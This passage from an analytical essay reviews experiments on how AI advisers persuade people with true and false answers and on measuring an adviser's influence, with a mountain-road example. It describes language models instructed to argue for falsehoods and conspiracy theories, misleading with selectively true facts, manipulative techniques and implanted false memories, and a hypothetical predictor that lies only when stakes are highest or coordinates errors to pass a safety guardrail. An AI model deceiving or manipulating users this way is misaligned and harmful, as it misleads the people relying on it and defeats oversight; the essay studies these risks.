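In a follow-up experiment with DeepSeek v3, truthful advice raised accuracy by 8.3 points and deceptive advice lowered it by 17.5. This time the false answers had the larger effect even in terms of odds. They divided the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, while true answers multiplied them by 1.7.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) has the same problem with how far ratings had room to move. Its 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw a verdict from GPT-3, an early language model, and could revise their answer. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw an explanation. About half of the verdicts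 were wrong.

Deceptive explanations shifted ratings of headlines more than honest ones did, by an extra 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison. The difference may partly reflect people's initial ratings, since someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can't raise her rating much when an honest explanation agrees with her.

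Their comparison between deceptive verdicts with and without explanations doesn't have this weakness. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72, so the reasons an AI gives for a false answer add to its effect. Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict did less to make people believe false headlines.

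The trivia items also show how hard it can be to decide what counts as false. In its examples, the paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are bright orange.

### When the truth has an advantage

The clearest evidence that true answers change minds more than false ones comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. They asked participants to answer 30 two-option questions about science, probability, logic and facts, and to rate their confidence in each answer. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, either GPT-4.5 (in the first three experiments) or GPT-5 or another person (in the fourth).

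To compare true and false answers fairly, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and the truth of its answer did not depend on how accurate it had been before. The AI persuaded the participant in 81% of the conversations where it was right and 71% of those where it was wrong.

The size of this gap depended on how confident people were at the start. In the model that Jones and colleagues fitted to the data, the advantage of truth was about one percentage point among participants who were 50% confident in their original answer, and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Nearly all of the difference comes from people who were initially right. As confidence rises from 50% to 90%, the AI's estimated success rate falls from 82% to 60% among these people, but only from 83% to 77% among people who were wrong.

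A plausible explanation is that people who are confident and right often know something that conflicts with the false answer, while people who are unsure have little to check either answer against. This would also help explain why Costello and colleagues, who selected people who were unsure, found no average difference. If so, a true answer is more persuasive than a false one only to listeners who already know something about the subject.

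Some of the advantage also comes from the difficulty of defending a false answer. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The right answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. Across all the experiments with AI advisers, the models conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, but only once in 1,467 conversations when the answer was true. Without the conversations in which the model conceded, the overall advantage of truth in the pooled comparison just misses significance (p = 0.053), but the link with confidence remains.

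Discussion seems to matter too. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. Among those who got no feedback on their answers, correct hints changed 25% of minds and incorrect ones 32%, so there was no sign that truth helped. In conversations under the same conditions, advisers changed 81% of minds when they argued for true answers and 48% when they argued for false ones, but in this comparison the advisers that argued for true answers had also been right before.

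People had more trouble than the AI defending falsehoods. On the last question of the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones. The AI's gap between true and false answers was not quite significant (p = 0.06), and the experiment was too small to establish that this gap was narrower than the one for humans.

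### Persuading people with true claims

A model can also argue for a false conclusion using mostly true claims. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. Its arguments against conspiracy theories worked about as well as before, but the effect of its arguments for them fell by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points.

One reason was that the model failed to support the conspiracy in 15% of the conversations where it was instructed to, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did support the conspiracy, its effect was still only 64% as large as standard GPT-4o's.

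But belief in the theories still rose, and false claims don't seem to have been necessary for this. Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of conversations where the model's supporting claims were most accurate, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The models had selected suggestive facts and left out the context, much as the adviser on the mountain road mentioned the snowploughs but not the rockfall.

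These answers were misleading, and checking each sentence separately would miss much of what was wrong with them. When models were free to lie, they apparently seldom misled without also saying something false. Jones and colleagues found misleading statements without any false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, although the people who checked the coding often disagreed about what counted as misleading.

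When the researchers told GPT-5.2, one of the newer models, to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. The other three models in the fourth experiment usually complied, so safeguards against such instructions were possible but not standard.

### Do more persuasive systems make more false claims?

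The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers compared their opinions afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also used AI to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and professional fact-checkers tested the method on a sample.

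The models argued for opinions, such as support for a policy, which the researchers did not classify as true or false. The study therefore can't show whether people are easier to persuade of truths than of falsehoods. Overall, 81% of the claims the models used to support those opinions were accurate.

The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. With it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions, but accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. This version also shifted opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and its claims were about 12.5 percentage points less accurate. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted opinion by an estimated 15.9 points,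 and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion increased with the number of claims, and that inaccurate claims gave no extra benefit after accounting for this number, so the false claims weren't necessarily what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims, by 2.5 percentage points, but was no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because such a small increase was unlikely to have much effect. Still, the results fit the idea that models that make many claims quickly also make more mistakes. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate without making them less persuasive, so the trade-off between accuracy and persuasion isn't inevitable.

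The comparison between models in the conspiracy experiments suggests the same thing. Gemini made false claims more than twice as often as Claude when it argued for conspiracy theories, but raised belief less. The experiments compared only a few models, so other differences between them could easily explain this result.

Requiring a model to be accurate made a large difference for conspiracy theories, though, while allowing it to make things up made no difference in politics. This may be because there is plenty of true evidence for either side of most political questions, so a model gains little by inventing claims. There is much less true evidence for a false conspiracy theory.

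### Corrections

Costello and colleagues showed everyone who had heard a model argue for a conspiracy theory a notice that the model might have used false information. These participants then had a second conversation, in which a new copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the first. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level.

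This shows that people were willing to change their minds again. But participants who heard only arguments against their theory ended up about 12 points below their starting level of belief in the first experiment and 13 in the second. Those who were first misled and then corrected therefore remained about six to ten points more inclined to believe the theory than those participants. The false claims may have had a lasting effect, or the corrective conversation may have been less persuasive because it was meant to rebut particular claims rather than make the best case against the theory.

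The correction was also unusually thorough. It came within minutes, dealt with each person's own conversation and followed an admission that the AI might have deceived them. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot at home would rarely receive such a correction. Danry and colleagues only told participants at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive, and did not measure whether this changed their beliefs.

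In *Belief Echoes* (2016), the political scientist Emily Thorson found that false claims about a politician could still shape the attitudes of people who had accepted a correction. Costello and colleagues asked participants after the correction whether they still believed the theory, but they might have found more lasting damage if they had also asked about attitudes. A person who no longer thinks the government is spraying chemicals from aircraft may still trust it less than before.

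### How long the effects last

Few of these experiments followed people beyond a single session. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some of their participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. They did not report separate results for people who had heard accurate claims and people who had heard inaccurate ones, so the finding provides little evidence about whether the effects of false claims fade faster than those of true ones.

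Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, studied people known to have received false information. They showed 200 participants a silent video of a robbery and then questioned most of them about it, by survey or chatbot. Five of the 25 questions were misleading. One asked about a security camera at the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", which presupposed that they had come by car, although they had arrived on foot. One of the chatbots also used a language model to confirm and elaborate on the participants' answers.

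Chan and colleagues tested people's memories immediately afterwards. Those who had talked to this chatbot gave false answers on 36.4% of the five points, compared with 10.8% for those who had not been questioned. A week later, the chatbot group was at 36.8%, but the other group had risen to 20.4%, which reduced the difference from about 26 percentage points to 16. The experiment shows that false suggestions can last for a week, but not whether they last longer than true ones, because no group talked to a truthful chatbot.

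This evidence doesn't show what happens over many months, or when someone consults the same system every day. The experiments also assigned the models a position to argue. An AI that makes a mistake in passing might persuade people more easily because it doesn't seem to be trying to persuade them, or less easily because it doesn't argue for the claim.

### Finding out that the adviser was wrong

Jones and colleagues tested what people learn from an adviser's record. In their third experiment, the AI was either right about each of the first four questions or wrong about all of them. The fifth question was the one the participant had been most confident of getting right, and the AI always argued for a wrong answer to it.

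Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation agreed with the AI's final false claim 67% of the time if it had been right in every earlier conversation, and 21% if it had been wrong in every one. Among participants who received no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a significant difference. So people without feedback kept trusting an AI that had always been wrong, while those with feedback were misled most often by an AI that had always been right.

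Quiz takers in the study by Liu and colleagues became somewhat more resistant to Claude's wrong answers. The share who accepted them fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while acceptance of its right answers did not change significantly. People also followed Claude's advice less after it had argued for a wrong answer and they had stayed at least 80% confident of the right one. They could learn from such an error because they already knew the answer.

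In ordinary life people can also look things up. Liu and colleagues banned web searches and other AI tools, and Jones and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so. These rules keep outside information from affecting the comparisons, but they may make false answers look more persuasive than they would be to someone who checks. People may not check often, though. They often ask an AI because they don't know the answer themselves, and for questions about history or personal relationships they may never find a clear answer.

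## Does a measure of influence need information to be true?

Most of the experiments on persuasive AI recorded how far people's beliefs moved and checked the accuracy of the claims separately. A general measure of an adviser's influence could work the same way. It would be meant to show how much an adviser can change what people believe and do, so that someone can decide how closely to supervise it or whether to let it answer certain questions.

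Such a measure would be useful in arguments about AI safety. An AI system that answers questions and takes no other actions, often called an oracle, may seem safe because it only provides information. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a system without goals of its own called Scientist AI, acknowledges that an oracle's answers still affect the world because users base decisions on them. The safety argument therefore depends on how much influence the answers have, and requiring information to be true would distort any estimate of that influence. If only true content counted as information, a system that told users only falsehoods would provide none, so by this argument it would be the safest system, even though its answers could still affect users' decisions.

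Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the Scientist AI proposal, which combines honesty with a guardrail. They call a predictor honest if its probabilities are calibrated and it does not choose its answers for their effects, so an honest answer can still be wrong. They also treat giving an answer as an action. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer. If the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold, the system withholds it.

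Suppose 1% of drivers who get no answer about the mountain road end up at the barrier, compared with 10% of those who hear "open". The log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) rise by about 2.4, and the system will withhold the answer if its threshold is lower than that. This test can block a true answer and allow a false one. The guardrail in effect measures influence on one kind of outcome.

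### What a measure of influence has to do

A measure of influence should be zero when an answer leaves its receiver exactly as she would have been without it. Scarantino accepts a similar condition for natural information, which is zero when a signal leaves a probability unchanged. His measure is negative when the probability falls, but a measure of the size of an influence should ignore the sign, because talking a driver out of a trip influences her as much as talking her into one.

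Ignoring the sign also stops effects from cancelling out. If the adviser says "open" on half of mornings and "closed" on the other half, the driver's probability that the road is open goes to 0.9 or 0.1. The average is 0.5, the same as if she had never asked. The prosecutor's reports left the judge's average belief unchanged in the same way. Yet the driver's plans depend every morning on what the adviser said.

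The measure should use the receiver's own probabilities, because a signal can still affect receivers after it stops indicating anything, as the kingsnakes' rings apparently did. It should cover what people do as well as what they believe. Suppose crossing the mountain is worth 1 to the driver, staying at home is worth 0, and a wasted trip is worth −3. She should set off only if she thinks the road is at least 75% likely to be open. An answer that raised her probability from 0.5 to 0.74 would leave her at home, while one that raised it from 0.74 to 0.76 would make her set off.

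The measure also has to specify what it compares the answer with, because influence is a difference. Fallis and Lewis describe a game in which an amphibious female can send a signal that makes a male think she is probably terrestrial. He then takes her to dry land, and she gains 4. If he had known her type, he would have chosen the water, and she would have gained nothing. If she had told him nothing, he would have chosen the beach, and she would have gained 12. The signal changes his choice in either comparison, but it leaves her better off than if he had known the truth and worse off than if she had stayed silent.

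For an adviser, silence is usually the more useful comparison, because the practical question is often whether to let it answer. But people who get no answer from one source may ask another. A study that compares a chatbot with silence could therefore find a large effect that would mostly disappear if the comparison were a web search.

### One answer under each account

The accounts of information differ most clearly on the original example. The driver starts with a probability of 0.5 for "open" and raises it to 0.9 after hearing "open" from an adviser who is right nine times in ten.

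Dretske's definition requires the probability that the road is open, given the answer, to be 1. Here it is 0.9, so the answer never carries the information that the road is open. Under Floridi's definition, the answer is information only if the road is open. Neither result matches what the driver does, since she sets off whether or not the road is open.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's cont does have the same value, 1/2, in both cases, but it would still be 1/2 if the driver spoke no English or thought the adviser was a fool.

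A measure can also be truth-relative, meaning that it scores both true and false answers but scores them differently. One example is the logarithmic rule for accuracy, which gives the same figures as Skyrms's formula: a gain in accuracy of 0.85 bits if the road is open and a loss of 2.32 bits if it is closed. She loses more accuracy from a false answer than she gains from a true one because the rule heavily penalises confidence in something false.

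To measure how far she has moved, we can calculate Skyrms's quantity of information in a signal from her own probabilities:

0.9 log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 bits.

This quantity is also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old. It is 0.53 bits whether the road is open or closed, because the state of the road does not appear in the formula. Fallis and Lewis note that the logarithmic rule amounts to using the same divergence to compare a person's probabilities with the truth. So the same formula can measure both how far the driver's probabilities have moved and how much closer they are to the truth.

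The table adds two cases. In one, the adviser has started to guess but the driver trusts the answers as much as ever. In the other, the adviser says the road is both open and closed, and the driver ignores this.

| | "Open", road open | "Open", road closed | "Open", adviser guessing | "Open and closed", ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske: information that the road is open? | No | No | No | No |
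| Floridi: information? | Yes | No | Only if the road is open | No |
| cont | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Change in accuracy (bits) | +0.85 | −2.32 | −0.74 on average | 0 |
| Shift in the driver's probabilities (bits) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| What the driver does | Sets off | Sets off | Sets off | Stays at home |

Only the shift matches the driver's behaviour in all four columns. A measure of influence needs to be more than truth-neutral. Both cont and the shift ignore truth, but cont gives its highest score to the contradiction, the one answer that has no effect.

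Under the divergence, an answer that raises a probability from 1% to 10% scores 0.21 bits, slightly more than the 0.19 bits for one that raises it from 50% to 75%. That may suit someone who worries about rare disasters, since the first answer makes the event ten times as probable. Someone who wants to predict a vote would probably prefer the difference in percentage points. Both measures satisfy the requirements for beliefs, and neither depends on whether the answer is true.

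### Misplaced trust

With the reliable adviser, 0.53 bits is how much information the adviser's answers carry about the road on average, how much the driver's accuracy improves on average, and how far each answer shifts her probabilities. The three agree because the driver correctly believes that the adviser is right 90% of the time. The next table shows what happens if her trust stays the same while the adviser's reliability changes.

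| How often the adviser is right | Information the answers carry (bits) | Average change in accuracy (bits) | Shift in the driver's probabilities (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | +0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70% | 0.12 | −0.10 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.74 | 0.53 |
| 0% | 1 | −2.32 | 0.53 |

The adviser who guesses changes the driver's beliefs as much as before but makes them less accurate on average. The answers of the adviser who is right 70% of the time carry some information, and the driver would gain from them if she gave them a probability of 0.7. Because she gives them 0.9, she loses more through overconfidence than she gains from the information. At that level of trust, an adviser has to be right about 73% of the time for her to break even.

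The first row is the best case for a measure that depends on the source's actual reliability. If people trust a system no more than its record justifies, the information its answers carry about the road limits how far they can shift people's beliefs on average. Under that condition, one could argue that a system that provides little information has little influence on belief. The other three rows show what happens when the condition doesn't hold. Even when it does, a small amount of information can change many decisions, as the prosecutor's investigation did.

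### Information with a negative value

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define information by its effect on survival, and by their definition it can be harmful. They divide the world into a system, such as a bacterium, and its environment. The two may be correlated, for instance if the bacterium's internal state depends on the direction of food. They then compare what happens to the system over some period with what would happen without these correlations. The difference in the system's "viability" is the value of the information.

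Viability measures how well a system maintains its existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define it as negative entropy, which is high when the system is likely to stay within a small range of states, but they allow other definitions. They imagine scrambling the correlations between a system and its surroundings. Swapping rocks between fields makes little difference to whether the rocks survive the year, so the rocks' information about their surroundings has almost no value. Birds that have stored food in a forest would be more likely to die if someone moved them to random places, so their information has a high value.

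A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if the correlation between its internal state and the food's direction were scrambled, so its information has a negative value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that this is how information can "misrepresent" the world in their theory. The correlation may be perfect, but the bacterium's response makes the internal state a misrepresentation.

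They measure the amount of information separately from its value. The amount is the smallest correlation that would leave the system's viability unchanged, and it can never be negative. In their computer model, an agent starts in the middle of five locations and knows which one contains food, which is 2.32 bits of information. But the agent can eat as soon as it is within one step of the food, so which of the three middle locations holds the food doesn't matter, and only 1.37 of the 2.32 bits affect its survival. In a variant where the agent moves away from the food, its information has a negative value.

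Separating amount from value in this way is attractive for measuring influence, since harmful effects can still count as large. However, the account depends on a correlation between the system and its environment, and an adviser can influence people without such a correlation.

The driver's payoffs can replace viability here. Kolchinsky and Wolpert would regard this as a step backwards, because they want a measure that does not depend on goals an observer assigns. Scrambling would pair the driver's belief each morning with the state of the road on some other morning. She would still set off half the time, but the road would be open on only half of her trips, and she would lose 0.5 per morning on average. The table compares her actual results with this outcome and with never asking, which is worth 0.

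| How often the adviser is right | Gain or loss compared with scrambling | Gain or loss compared with never asking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| 70% | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0% | −1 | −1.5 |

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method assigns a value of 0 to the adviser who guesses, because there is no correlation to scramble, and the amount of information is also 0. Yet the driver loses half a point every morning because this adviser sends her on trips she would not otherwise have made. With the adviser who is right 70% of the time, one of the two comparisons shows a gain and the other a loss. Scrambling measures how much the driver benefits from the connection between her beliefs and the road, not how much she benefits from having an adviser.

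Later work has applied the framework to more complex cases. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) used it for simulated agents that forage for food. *The Physics of Life* (2025) reports that noise in a forager's senses had no effect on its survival up to a point, after which survival fell steadily as the noise increased. The driver has a similar threshold. Her trust in the word "open" could fall from 0.9 to 0.76 without changing what she does, so a study that recorded only her trips would not detect the change in her beliefs.

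*Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) removes survival from the account. The Buddha's teachings, for example, changed the course of history, but this had little to do with whether he or his descendants survived. Bartlett compares the probabilities of a system's possible futures when a piece of information is intact and when it is scrambled or erased. The measure is the difference between the two sets of probabilities, divided by the number of bits scrambled. It doesn't depend on whether the information is true or beneficial, so a false "open" scores as much as a true one if both send the driver up the mountain.

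Bartlett uses a symmetrical version of the divergence, which can be at most 1 bit before the division. Suppose we distinguish only two futures, one in which the driver sets off and one in which she stays at home. If we compare "open" with silence, the difference is the full 1 bit, because she goes in one case and stays in the other. If we compare "open" with a random choice between "open" and "closed", the difference is only 0.31 bits, because the random word would send her off half the time. The choice of comparison matters as much here as it did for the amphibious female.

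Dividing by the number of bits also means that a long answer scores lower than a short one with the same effect. That suits Bartlett's interest in how something as small as a strand of DNA can have such large effects, but anyone supervising an adviser will care more about the total effect. The measure also doesn't reflect how much is at stake. If a false answer replaces one certain outcome with another, the difference before the division is 1 bit, whether the driver is delayed for a morning or killed.

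### How truth affects influence

The strongest argument for including truth is that false answers often lose their influence. Suppose the driver is 95% sure that the adviser is right nine times in ten, but allows a 5% chance that the adviser is guessing. When she hears "open", she thinks the answer is 88% likely to be true and sets off. If she reaches a barrier, she should be only 79% sure that the adviser is reliable. She thinks the next "open" is 82% likely to be true, so she sets off again. If she reaches a second barrier, her confidence that the adviser is reliable falls to 43%. She thinks a third "open" is only 67% likely to be true, so she stays at home.

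After she sees two errors, this adviser no longer influences her trips, and the shift in her probabilities falls from 0.47 bits to 0.09. A truthful adviser would not have lost her trust so quickly. On this view, a measure that ignores truth exaggerates what a liar can achieve, because it counts each lie as if nobody would discover it.

But trust falls only when people notice an error, and a driver who stays home because of a false "closed" doesn't notice one. An adviser who wanted to keep people off the mountain could therefore keep lying indefinitely. A true "open" can also lose trust if a rockfall closes the road before the driver arrives and she blames the adviser. So how long an adviser's influence lasts depends on what people find out and whom they blame, which is only loosely related to whether the answers are true.

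Plans based on false beliefs also tend to fail, but the adviser may not mind. An adviser who wants the driver to deliver a parcel on the other side of the mountain gains nothing by sending her up a closed road, but one who owns a hotel beside the barrier might gain a customer. A false answer can work as well as a true one for getting the driver to set off, yet be useless for getting her across. Truth therefore often matters a great deal when we measure influence over outcomes rather than over beliefs or first steps.

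A measure of influence can capture the effects of lying without requiring information to be true. If researchers track people for long enough, lost trust and failed plans will show up as reductions in influence. Researchers can then see how quickly lies stop working, and for what purposes. If the measure counted only true answers, nobody could use it to find out whether lies work less well than truths.

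Two answers with opposite effects can also both be true. Suppose the café at the top of the mountain opens only if enough drivers come. If the adviser tells everyone that it will be open, they go and it opens. If the adviser tells everyone that it will be closed, they stay at home and it stays shut. Either answer turns out to be true, so the adviser can decide whether the café opens without saying anything false. In both cases, if a driver's probability for the announced outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the driver's belief moves by 0.53 bits and its accuracy improves by 0.85 bits.

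Bengio and colleagues discuss such self-fulfilling predictions. In their design, training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, so it should not learn to favor one outcome over another. When several predictions would each come true, accuracy cannot determine which to give, so separate software chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. To detect such influence, a measure would have to record what happened to the café as well as what drivers believed about it.

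### Reporting size and accuracy separately

A truth-neutral measure of influence cannot by itself show whether an answer helped or harmed. The simplest remedy is to report both the size of the effect and the gain or loss in accuracy.

The size of an answer's effect and the average gain in accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose the driver trusts the reliable adviser too much and raises her probability to 0.99 instead of 0.9 when she hears "open". The size of the effect rises from 0.53 to 0.92 bits, but the average gain in accuracy falls from 0.53 to 0.32 bits, because she loses 5.64 bits on the one answer in ten that is wrong. An adviser could cause this by sounding more certain than the evidence allowed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives a related reason for wanting a system that averages over all plausible explanations of its data. A system that arbitrarily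 settled on one explanation could be confidently wrong about whether an action was safe.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) also measured a model's effects on people separately from its conduct. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India considered questions about public policy, finance or health. Some discussed them with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side, and others read information cards. The researchers measured changes in belief and asked participants to make commitments, including financial ones. They also counted how often the model used manipulative techniques, such as exploiting people's biases.

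The number of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed, so neither figure could replace the other. The number of techniques describes the adviser's methods, not the accuracy of the resulting beliefs. Someone could manipulate people into believing something true, for instance by frightening them into accepting good medical advice. Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as harmful in itself because it bypasses people's reasoning, but regard its outcome as harmful only if people act or believe against their own interests.

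The information cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows what a conversation with the model added to one-sided reading. It might underestimate the model's effect on people who would otherwise have read nothing.

A more accurate belief does not always benefit the person who holds it. The driver who learns from a true answer that the road is open may set off and have an accident, while the mechanic who wrongly believes that the husband left the car's lights on suffers no harm. A full assessment would need a third number for how well things turned out. That number is the hardest to obtain, because people disagree about what is good for them and the consequences of advice can take years to appear. The change in accuracy is a rough substitute when the belief guides the decision.

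Accuracy sometimes can't be measured. Nobody can say whether a conversation about tax policy made someone's opinion more accurate unless it concerned a question of fact. We can still measure how much the opinion changed, which is a practical advantage of measuring influence and accuracy separately. A single score that combined them would be unavailable whenever the truth was unknown, and people may be least likely to notice that someone has misled them in those cases.

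Averages can also hide the answers that matter most. Suppose an adviser is right 99 times in 100, and the driver gives each answer a 0.9 chance of being right. The adviser then improves her accuracy by 0.82 bits on average, close to the maximum for that level of trust. That average would be the same whether the one wrong answer came on an ordinary morning or on the morning of a landslide. An adviser who wanted to do harm could tell the truth nearly all the time and lie only on mornings when there was a landslide.

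Bengio and colleagues consider a version of this problem in which they expect a dangerous predictor to underestimate harm on a set of related questions, in a coordinated way, so that the guardrail lets a harmful plan through. Their argument for safety is that such predictors are rare and that training gives no direct signal that would favour them. Their result about overconfidence applies to typical questions and allows for rare ones on which the system is confidently wrong. They also measure danger against what the system could reasonably infer from its data, not against the truth, and their guarantee excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. For a system like this, it would be most informative to report the size of the effect and the change in accuracy separately for the questions on which a false answer could do the most damage.
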